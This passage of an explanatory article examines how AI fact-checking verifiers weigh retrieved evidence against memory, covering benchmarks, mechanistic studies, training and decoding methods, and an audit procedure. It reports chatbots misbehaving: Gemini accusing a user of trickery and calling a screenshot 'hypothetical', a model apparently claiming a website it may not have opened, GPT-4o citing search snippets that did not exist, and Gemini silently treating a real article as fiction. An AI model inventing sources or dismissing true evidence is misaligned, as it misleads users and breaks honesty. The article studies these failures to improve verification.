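Phi-4 shows the clearest sign of defaulting to "false". Its errors were far more consistent on claims about events after its training than on older claims. Outdated facts probably don't explain this, because few of the thousands of events can have contradicted a specific fact Phi-4 had stored. When shown correct evidence, Phi-4 still kept about three quarters of these wrong verdicts.

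A model that gives the same verdict every time without evidence can still change it when shown the evidence. Qwen3-32B initially refuted 79.4 percent of the recent claims in every run, but it accepted most of them once it had the evidence.

The figures for Gemini-2.5-flash and Phi-4 probably overstate how often these models would reject ordinary news. The test leaves out new claims that the models judged correctly without evidence, so the remaining claims are ones they were less likely to accept. One excluded claim was that Everton, an English football club, would play its last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025. GPT-4o-mini gave its cutoff as October 2023 but accepted the claim, reasoning that the club had announced its move and that the season usually ends in May. Sun and colleagues call this a hallucination and excluded such cases because they couldn't separate sound inference from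 luck.

Some of the errors may also have little to do with memory. Claims from Wikipedia's pages often contain several details. The Everton claim, for example, also gives the ground's age, the name of the new stadium and the season when the club would move there. If the cited article omits one of these, a careful verifier might answer "not enough information", but the test doesn't offer that verdict.

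### A test that rewards agreement

Llama 3 8B's low error rate of 2.67 percent doesn't show that the model reads its evidence well, because every claim in the test is true and the evidence is supposed to support it. A program that answered "support" whenever it received any text would make no errors.

Llama's results on older claims suggest that it may partly be answering "support" whenever a claim comes with text. False evidence overturned most of its confident, correct verdicts on those claims. Most of those correct verdicts were refutations, and a model that answered "support" to any claim that came with text would have changed every refutation to "support".

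A better test would pair each article with a true claim and a false one. For example, it would pair a report on Everton's last match with one claim that gives the correct date and another that gives a date a week earlier. It would also pair the true claim with an unrelated article. The right verdicts for these three pairs would be "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so a model that always gave the same answer would be right a third of the time.

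Sun and colleagues conclude that models accept new knowledge more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. They cite GPT-4o-mini's odds of correcting an uncertain error, but these are among the odds in the paper that don't match the correction rates. The rates are much closer together than the odds, at 68.25 percent for recent claims and 57.59 percent for older ones. The evidence could explain a difference of this size, because the recent claims come with news reports of the event, which may settle them more directly than the evidence for older claims does.

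DeepSeek-V3 corrected 46.58 percent of its confident errors on recent claims and 40.75 percent on older ones. The paper calls the model "genuinely evidence-driven" because these shares are similar. But the evidence was correct in both cases, so a verifier that followed it would have corrected most of its errors.

### When no memory opposes a false passage

A model can't use its memory to challenge a false report of an event it knows nothing about. On FutureBench's questions about events after the models' cutoffs, Lai and Huang found that six models adopted between 71.6 and 94.1 percent of the planted false answers under the Baseline prompt. DeepSeek-V3 adopted 93.4 percent, and GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0 percent, up from 42.7 percent on earlier events.

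DeepSeek-V3 was therefore easy to mislead about new events in FutureBench but often rejected true reports of them in PAVE. The form of the task may explain much of this. A question such as "Who won the election?" presupposes that an election happened, and only the passage provides the name the model needs. When checking a claim, the model can simply answer "false". Defaulting to "false" may thus be a particular problem for verifiers, and question-answering tests would mostly miss it.

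A chatbot with web access can compare a false report with other sources. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, but the chatbots handled them surprisingly well. NPR advises more caution about the AI summaries that some search engines place above their results.

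### What search results change

Searching can make a verifier too willing to give a verdict. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write 47 news reports from prompts that contained errors. Some prompts described an invented event, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and others gave the wrong date, place or participants for a real one. Most were set in 2024. The researchers extracted 697 claims by hand and checked each one themselves. GPT-4o then judged the claims twice, first from memory and then with up to five results from a Google search.

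With the search results, the share of claims given a correct verdict with either sound reasoning or no reasoning rose from 49 to 69 percent. The share given a wrong verdict also rose, from 4.7 to 13 percent, while the share left without a verdict fell from 45 to 16 percent. The next table gives the number of true and false claims behind these figures. Each pair shows the result without search, then with it.

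| GPT-4o's response | 165 true claims | 532 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143, 111 | 201, 371 |
| Correct, with faulty reasoning | 0, 1 | 5, 10 |
| Wrong | 4, 24 | 29, 68 |
| No verdict | 18, 29 | 297, 83 |

The whole improvement came from the false claims. On the true ones, GPT-4o did worse with search results, wrongly rejecting 24 with them and 4 without. False claims made up 76 percent of the set, so a program that called every claim false would have beaten GPT-4o with search, which was right on 71 percent even counting correct verdicts reached through faulty reasoning.

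GPT-4o also accepted more false claims, 68 compared with 29, so a growing tendency to answer "false" can't be the full explanation. It gave definite verdicts more readily, both true and false. The prompts may have contributed, because the one used without search gives the current date and the sample prompt for search results doesn't. Without the date, a model can't easily determine whether an event has happened yet.

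The search found nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was wrong on 10. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt encouraged it to guess "false" by introducing the search results and then presenting an empty list. The same default to "false" appears when a model remembers nothing about a claim. An empty search can be evidence that a claim is false, since news sites would certainly have covered a volcano in Massachusetts. But it is weak evidence against a quote from the town manager of Watertown, which GPT-4o also judged false, attributing the words to another official.

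In one of these cases, GPT-4o cited evidence that didn't exist. The claim was that the basketball player Russell Westbrook had posted a message congratulating "PG" on an amazing career. The search returned no results, but GPT-4o wrote that "the provided snippets indicate" that the message was addressed to Paul George, who had announced his retirement. It could have guessed the name from the initials. It also called the claim false at the start of its explanation and accurate at the end.

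Memory was probably not the main cause of GPT-4o's errors when it could search. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. But they sorted the errors by what the search had returned, so GPT-4o may have relied on memory in some of the 55 cases.

### Chatbots that denied real events

Several people have published cases of chatbots denying events that had plainly happened. What these cases show depends on whether the chatbot had searched the web, because a denial without a search reflects only the model's memory and habits.

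In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data went only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of tricking it. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. It accepted the date once it could search the web, and told him it had "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

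This case comes close to a verifier overriding its evidence, since Karpathy offered proof and the model rejected it. But a user's word is weaker evidence than a search result, and people do try to deceive chatbots. The model accepted the evidence when it came from a source the user didn't control.

A model can also disbelieve a text without telling the user. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the discussion forum *LessWrong*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction article about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then turned to improving the article's flow and clarity. This may do little harm in editing, but a fact-checking model that regards its evidence as fiction has a reason to ignore it.

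An older version of Gemini behaved similarly. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports telling Gemini 2.5 that the date was 29 March 2025. The model insisted that it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". It also claimed to have opened a website that shows the current time and found the date May 2024 there. If the account is accurate, the model either received an old copy of the page or invented a source that agreed with its memory.

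Nobody has established why these models treated the present as hypothetical. A commenter in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another forum discussion, wonders whether it is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text and often invents a strange situation to justify them. If this guess is right, that training also made the models more likely to treat true text as suspect.

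The best-documented denial concerns the capture of Nicolás Maduro. On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured him, the magazine *WIRED* asked several chatbots about the event. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, it used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media might have confused the user. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

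*WIRED* attributed the denials to the models' knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers infer that ChatGPT hadn't searched the first time. This is hard to confirm because companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search.

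Perplexity's denial is harder to classify, because Perplexity normally runs a search for every answer. It replied that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the question, and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The claim about Maduro came from outdated memory. The claim about missing evidence was a default to "false", but a reader would have assumed that Perplexity had looked for reports and found none. A spokesperson said that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it, so the answer may have relied on old data.

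None of these accounts confirms that a chatbot retrieved accurate reports and still denied the event. The closest case is a test by Republic World (2026) on 5 January. Most chatbots used live web results to answer accurately about Maduro, but ChatGPT gave an answer that the reporter considered ambiguous.

A larger study also suggests that chatbots seldom reject accurate reports once they find them. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News reports over two weeks in February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Failure to find relevant material accounted for 38.8 percent of the errors, and relying on a related source with different facts accounted for another 32.7 percent.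 When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

These results are much better than those of Gemini-2.5-flash in PAVE, but the tasks differ. The questions behind these results were multiple choice and assumed that the events had happened, so a chatbot had little opportunity to deny them. In a smaller check with free-form answers, accuracy was 16 to 17 percent lower.

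The chatbots had more trouble when the researchers added a false detail to the question. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19.0 percent, while Grok 4's was 70.0 percent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59 percent, but Stanford HAI explains that its searches often recovered the correct facts.

### Why old claims make a verifier look better

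Most fact-checking datasets consist of claims older than the models tested on them, so the published verdicts may be in the training data. Researchers call this data leakage. A model trained on these verdicts can answer correctly even when it fails to use the retrieved evidence, but it can't recall a verdict on a claim made after its training.

Suppose a verifier bases its verdict on the evidence for 70 of 100 claims, always correctly, and falls back on memory for the other 30. If its memory is right on 80 percent of old claims, it will get 24 of those 30 right and score 94. On new claims, if half of the 30 are true and the verifier defaults to "false", it will get 15 right and score 85. If it abstains instead, it will score 70, even though its use of evidence is the same in all three cases.

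Researchers can measure the effect by comparing claims from before and after a model's training cutoff. FutureBench shows that models can answer far fewer questions from memory after the cutoff. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 78 percent of the earlier questions (1,422 of 1,825), while the six models tested on later questions answered between 1.3 and 10.0 percent correctly.

But accuracy doesn't always fall after a model's training cutoff. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, compiled 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. GPT-4o correctly judged 72.57 percent of the claims from before its cutoff and 80.45 percent of those from after it.

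This doesn't show that leakage is harmless. GPT-4o declined to classify 43 percent of the claims, so its overall accuracy of 73.31 percent can only refer to the claims it classified. If it declined more of the difficult claims after its cutoff, its accuracy would rise even though it had less information about the events. The mix of claims also changed, because Saju and colleagues took claims up to 2020 from an existing dataset and later ones from a feed of published fact-checks. If a larger share of the newer claims were false, a model that defaults to "false" would do better on them without having any information about the events.

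A model's memory can also be useful for checking claims about events after its cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test on 800 false claims that an AI system had written about eight events after a model's cutoff. Researchers asked the model for a verdict on each claim and the basis for it. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore, the model reported having no reliable basis for 55 to 63 percent of its verdicts. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the figure was only 17 percent. Conspiracy theories about the Forum are older than the model, so it could reject a new claim about implanted microchips from general knowledge.

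By its own account, the model could use general knowledge to refute 122 of the 240 false claims in the researchers' main test. That account may be wrong, but the problem is real. A verifier that rejected these claims despite false evidence would seem to have judged the passage well, when it might have needed only its memory.

It therefore makes sense to ask each model about each claim without evidence, whatever the claim's date, as Lai and Huang do with their questions. Benchmarks built from recent events also become outdated, because later models will have those events in their training data. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions and passages for repeated tests, adding a new set from more recent events, and reporting the two separately. If researchers only replaced the old questions, they couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from the difficulty of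 the new questions. Yao and colleagues try to slow the leakage of their claims into later models' training data by sharing them only on request.

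## Methods that tie the verdict to the evidence

Developers can make a verifier rely more on the evidence in its prompt and less on facts stored in its weights. They can train it differently, change how it turns probabilities into words, or add software that chooses between its answers.

### How recall and copying compete

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the balance between copying from the prompt and recalling a fact. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model continues with "Google" if it copies and "Apple" if it recalls the fact. They tested GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia 6.9B.

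Both models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and adds to it in every layer:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the list after layer l. The contribution of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, is aˡ, and the contribution of its MLP, which processes each token separately, is mˡ. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers can convert a single head's contribution in the same way to see whether it gives a higher score to "Google" or "Apple".

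GPT-2 copied the false answer in 96 percent of the prompts. The competition between the false and true answers took place mostly in the later layers, and attention heads influenced it more than the MLPs did. Several heads raised the score of the copied word. Two others provided about 70 percent of the total push in the opposite direction by attending to the copied word, "Google", and lowering its score, not by raising the score of the true answer, "Apple".

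In these prompts, a model that answers from memory has therefore processed the supplied text and suppressed it. This is more like disbelieving the passage than ignoring it, although lowering one word's score is much simpler than judging a passage false.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. This changed only 2 of the model's 33,264 attention values but raised the share of remembered answers from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia, changing three values raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

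If a few heads control the outcome, a developer might be able to make a verifier follow its evidence by weakening them. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that this is unlikely to work as well in newer models. They confirmed most of the original findings for GPT-2 and Pythia. But in Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer raised that answer's share only from 15 to 22 percent. This model may involve more heads, or the method of reading scores may miss some of them.

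The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, GPT-2's share of remembered answers rose from 5.0 to 49.8 percent without any change to the model. When they also strengthened the two heads, GPT-2 copied the answer for only 175 of 4,329 prompts. But about a third of its answers then matched neither source, so suppressing the supplied text doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the right fact.

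A verifier also has to compare the passage with the claim, because the passage doesn't normally contain the word "refuted" for it to copy. This comparison probably involves many more parts of the model than copying does.

### Training with and without the evidence

Deng and colleagues train the whole behaviour instead of adjusting particular heads. Their method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), turns each training claim into two examples. For the claim that Queen formed in London, the first example contains all the sentences, and the correct output is "supported" with a citation of the sentence that says so. The second omits that sentence, and the correct output is "not enough information" with no citation.

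Training reduces the following loss:

Loss = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S \ E\*)

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct verdict l\* and the gold evidence E\*, given the claim c and all the sentences S. The second is small when the model gives a high probability to "not enough information" (NEI) and an empty citation list (∅) after the gold evidence is removed. Suppose the model gives the right output a probability of 0.9 with the evidence but only 0.2 without it. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.72. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so its loss would be 0.11 and it would do little to correct the model.

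The second example is misleading if it still contains a sentence that says Queen formed in London, which can happen if FEVER's annotators didn't mark that sentence as evidence. To find such sentences, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen2.5-32B each identify evidence for the claim, then added any sentence that at least two of them chose to the marked evidence.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone and tested it on four sets of claims. The table compares REAL with ordinary fine-tuning, and all values are percentages. Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of a verifier's starting accuracy that is lost when its cited sentences are deleted.

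| Claims | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REAL | IS, ordinary | IS, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 | 95.66 | 10.75 | 99.06 |
| SciFact | 90.04 | 89.39 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 74.86 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 88.90 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

With the full evidence, the two models were almost equally accurate on FEVER. After the first deletion, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still labelled about 86 percent of the claims correctly, while the REAL model labelled fewer than 1 percent correctly.

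The comparison exaggerates how much of this difference comes from memory. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that label, while half of REAL's examples had it. Llama's IS on FEVER was 43.79 before any fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning made it much less likely to abstain. The model may have learned to choose between two labels whatever the text contained. A fairer comparison would include ordinary examples of insufficient evidence in both kinds of training.

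On Climate-FEVER, REAL's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper calls REAL's accuracy there the best, but only in comparison with models that weren't fine-tuned for the task. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of separate sentences from several sources, so a model trained to abstain when one decisive sentence is missing may also abstain when several weaker sentences together settle the claim. Every claim in the test was either supported or refuted, so each abstention counted as an error.

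REAL scores higher on the same claims, 68.69 percent to 61.85, under a stricter measure that also requires at least one correct evidence sentence. Much of that advantage comes from the added annotations, since REAL scored 56.56 percent without them. A service whose readers check the citations might reasonably accept REAL's lower accuracy.

REAL's training includes no false evidence, and Deng and colleagues tested only its response to deletion. A model could therefore satisfy both terms of the loss and still take its verdict from memory whenever a relevant sentence is present. One remedy would be a third example in which the altered evidence S′ supports the opposite verdict l′:

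Extra term = −log P(l′, E′ | c, S′)

Here E′ is the altered sentence the model should cite. VitaminC's contrasting sentences made ALBERT more responsive to changed evidence and could supply such examples.

### Amplifying the effect of the evidence

Context-aware decoding needs no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the supplied text and amplify the difference between its output probabilities. For a verifier, we can write the score of each possible verdict y as:

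score(y) = p(y | c, S) × [p(y | c, S) / p(y | c)]^α

The ratio in brackets is greater than 1 if the evidence made the verdict more likely. α sets how strongly the method amplifies that change, and setting it to 0 leaves the probabilities computed with the evidence unchanged. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them back into probabilities. In logits, the method multiplies the logit computed with the evidence by 1 + α and subtracts α times the logit computed without it.

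Suppose a verifier learned in training that Queen formed in London but is given evidence that the band formed in Manchester. The table shows how its verdict on the claim that Queen formed in London changes when α is 1.

| Verdict | From the claim alone | With the evidence | Score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refuted | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 1.60 | 0.80 |

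The evidence had made "refuted" four times as likely, but not likely enough to win. Amplifying the change reverses the verdict.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on the OPT, GPT, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families of models. They report that it improved LLaMA's scores on measures of factuality in summaries by 14.3 percent, and that it works especially well when the provided text contradicts what the model has learned. Amplifying the source's influence suits summarization because a summary should follow its source. The method has two weaknesses when used for fact-checking.

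If the evidence contains nothing about the claim, it may leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The ratio is then 1 for every verdict, and the method returns the verdict the model would have given from memory, whatever the value of α. The method can make the model abstain only if the evidence already raises the model's probability of abstaining.

The method can also turn a small loss of confidence into a wrong verdict. For example, a model might give "supported" a probability of 0.999 from memory and 0.96 after reading a passage that agrees in vague terms. The probability of "refuted" has then risen fortyfold, from 0.001 to 0.04. With α set to 1, the method gives "refuted" a probability of 0.63, even though the model rated "supported" far more likely both with and without the passage.

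Later methods try to control the adjustment. AdaCAD adapts it to how much the supplied text conflicts with the model's knowledge. Using a small α when the two sets of probabilities are close would avoid the error in the last example, where an α of 0.1 would keep "supported" at 0.94. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent what its subtitle calls "neutral regression", and *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) uses the model's attention to guide decoding. A verifier would still need another way to recognise evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

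### Choosing the steadier source

Sun and colleagues follow their PAVE experiments with a method that chooses between memory and evidence for each claim. They ask the model for a verdict several times with only the claim and several times with the evidence, then measure how much its probabilities vary in each case. The method uses the evidence unless the probabilities vary clearly less when the model answers from memory.

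For each run i, let pᵢ be the probability that the claim is true. The method first calculates the entropy H, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers both verdicts equally likely:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It then compares the entropy of the average probability with the average of the separate entropies:

JSD = H(average of pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the answers vary between runs. It is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers. If two runs both give a probability of 0.9, the JSD is 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The JSD is also 0 when the model is consistently unsure and answers 0.5 every time, because the answers don't vary.

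The choice depends on the difference between the two cases:

Δ = JSD from memory − JSD with evidence

If Δ is at or below a threshold of about −0.07, the method returns the verdict from memory. Otherwise it returns the verdict based on the evidence.

For example, a tested model such as GPT-4o-mini might read misleading evidence and reject the claim that arrests at school make students less likely to graduate. In this case, the model's answers from memory were almost perfectly steady, with a JSD of 0.0011, compared with 0.2239 when it used the evidence. The method therefore kept the verdict from memory, "supported", which was correct.

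For models that don't provide probabilities, Sun and colleagues count verdicts instead. In this example, the model answered "supported" in all ten runs from memory and "refuted" in all ten with the evidence, so the difference in consistency was 0. With the same threshold, this version would have chosen the evidence and returned the wrong verdict, the opposite of the result using probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for two models, with five runs for each source. It compares the method with the strongest alternative for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, that was asking the model whether the evidence was correct before using it. For Gemini-2.5-flash, it was having the model reason about its confidence in both answers.

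| Model and method | With false evidence | With correct evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, steadier source | 55.38 | 67.14 | 61.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the evidence first | 55.20 | 67.03 | 61.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, steadier source | 51.12 | 65.01 | 58.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning about both answers | 57.50 | 66.93 | 62.22 |

The method barely improved on the simpler one with GPT-4o-mini and did worse with Gemini. Its largest gain was with Mistral-7B, where it averaged 57.08 percent, compared with 50.50 percent for the next best method.

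These two models might have done as well by ignoring the evidence. A verifier that always answers from memory gets the same score with true and false evidence. In the main PAVE comparison, GPT-4o-mini was right from memory on 63.51 percent of claims and Gemini on 60.00 percent, both slightly above the averages for the steadier-source method. The two tests may not have used the same claims, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a method for choosing between sources should be compared with always using one of them.

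Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers from memory varied by similar amounts whether they were right or wrong. When the model had correct evidence, its right answers varied less than its wrong ones. The half of the signal based on answers from memory may therefore be little help in deciding whether to trust the model's memory.

This method deliberately lets the model override the evidence, so it doesn't tie every verdict to the retrieved passages. But the system can record which source each verdict came from. An operator could use that record to stop the system from attributing a verdict, in its explanation, to a passage the method had rejected.

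*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compares memory with retrieved text, using only prompts. The model writes down what it remembers, sets out the reasoning behind each source, and checks for contradictions. If a comparison is too complex, the model splits it into smaller ones until it resolves the conflict or reaches a step limit.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions paired with text that supported a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.40 to 22.30 percent on questions from ConflictBank and from 43.80 to 59.50 percent on questions from KRE. A model scores higher on this test by rejecting the supplied text, which is the opposite of what context-aware decoding tries to achieve.

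### Small verifiers trained on supplied text

A developer can also leave the verdict to a small model trained only to judge whether a document supports a statement. Tang, Laban and Durrett's MiniCheck (2024) takes this approach to check the output of larger models. Such a model is cheaper to run than a large one, and it probably stores fewer facts that it could use instead of the document.

But a model that has memorised few facts won't necessarily follow the evidence. BERT could label many FEVER claims from their wording alone, and in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Qwen3-0.6B followed fewer than half of the counterfactual passages. The training examples also matter, because a small verifier that has seen the same claim with supporting, contradicting and insufficient evidence can't reduce its training loss by memorising one verdict for that claim.

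MiniCheck's verdicts may also be too coarse for a fact-checking system. Deng and colleagues point out that it combines "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single "not supported" category. This is enough to stop a chatbot from making an unsupported statement, but a newsroom would still need to know whether the document contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it.

### What each method requires

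The methods serve different purposes, so their published scores can't be put in a single ranking. The table compares what a developer needs to use each one and what happens when the retrieved evidence is false.

| Method | What it favours | Access to the model | Main cost | When the evidence is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | The right verdict with evidence and abstention without it | Ability to fine-tune the model | Extra annotations and training, then one request per claim | Untested |
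| Context-aware decoding | A larger effect of the evidence on the output | Output probabilities with and without evidence | About twice the computation | Makes the model more likely to follow it |
| PAVE's arbitration | The steadier source | Probabilities, or repeated verdicts | Ten requests per claim with five runs for each source | Rejects it if memory is sufficiently steadier |
| Micro-Act | The true answer despite false text | Prompts only | Several steps per question | Rejects it more often than with ordinary prompts |
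| Small grounded verifiers | Agreement between a claim and the supplied text | Ability to train or run a separate model | Training, then a cheap check | Should follow it |

A service that must abstain when its search finds nothing useful has the strongest reason to use training like REAL's. Context-aware decoding may help a model that changes its verdict too little after reading a contradicting passage, but it doesn't address abstention. With both methods, another part of the system must judge whether the sources are reliable. PAVE's method and Micro-Act can sometimes protect a reader from a false source, but they do so by letting the model decide from memory.

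### Auditing a deployed verifier

An operator can check how a verifier uses its evidence without seeing the model's weights. Deng and colleagues note that repeated deletion is too expensive for routine use on a large scale, so it makes sense to audit a sample of claims:

1. **Record the prior verdict.** Ask for a verdict several times from the claim alone, with the usual labels and today's date. Keep the claims on which the model consistently answers "supported" or "refuted".
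2. **Record the ordinary verdict.** Ask again with the evidence that the system retrieved. Repeat the request to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.
3. **Remove the evidence.** Delete every sentence that settles the claim, including any the verifier didn't cite, and leave the rest. Have a person confirm that the remaining text no longer settles it.
4. **Reverse the evidence.** Change the deciding fact in every passage and title so that the text supports the opposite verdict. Have a person confirm that the new text is clear and plausible.
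5. **Compare the verdicts.** Use ordinary software to flag any verdict that doesn't change as expected.

Sun and colleagues found that the share of claims with inconsistent prior verdicts from Llama 3 8B levelled off only after about 20 runs, so an audit that uses five runs in the first step will treat some inconsistent verdicts as stable. Five may still be enough to choose claims for closer inspection.

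Steps 3 and 4 need human work, but the operator can reserve them for claims on which the ordinary verdict matches the prior one, since every override is among these. If the two verdicts differ, something other than a stable memory decided the ordinary verdict, and the repeated requests show whether chance is a likely explanation. If they match, the person checking the evidence may find an override immediately, because the original passages may contradict the verdict.

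Suppose the verifier answers "supported" both from memory and when given genuine supporting evidence. The next table gives the most likely interpretation of each later verdict.

| After removal | After reversal | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | Refuted | The verdict depends on the evidence |
| Not enough information | Supported | The verifier needs a relevant passage but doesn't follow its content |
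| Supported | Refuted | The verifier follows clear evidence but fills gaps from memory |
| Supported | Supported | Memory probably decides the verdict |

Removal and reversal catch different failures. A verifier trained with REAL should usually abstain after removal, but it might still fail the reversal test. A verifier that uses context-aware decoding should respond more strongly to a reversed passage, but it might return its prior verdict after removal. A binary checker such as MiniCheck should answer "not supported" in both tests, so the operator can't use its labels to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

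Operators should check a flagged verdict before attributing it to memory, because the verifier may have misread the edited passage, relied on a cue in the claim's wording, or recognised the edit as false. Asking the verifier to restate the deciding sentence can expose a misreading. A person should also read its explanation. If the verifier openly rejects the passage there, the reader at least knows that the verdict doesn't rest on it. The failure is more serious when the verifier cites the reversed passage as support for the old verdict, because the reader is then told that the verdict rests on evidence that contradicts it.

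Whether it is a fault for the verifier to openly reject the evidence depends on which source its prompt gives priority. If the prompt allows the verifier to doubt its evidence, the operator should also examine claims on which the prior verdict is wrong and the retrieved evidence is right, because keeping the wrong verdict is harmful whichever source has priority.

The size of the sample limits what the audit can show. Suppose the operator reverses the evidence for 100 randomly chosen claims and the verifier changes its verdict every time. The true rate of persistence could still be about 3 percent, because a verifier with that rate would pass all 100 tests about 5 percent of the time:

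0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A service that checks 10,000 similar claims a month could then issue around 300 verdicts that would stay the same if their evidence were reversed. The operator should repeat the audit whenever the model or its prompt changes, and include claims about recent events, because a newer model may have memorized facts that the previous one could get only from the retrieved evidence.
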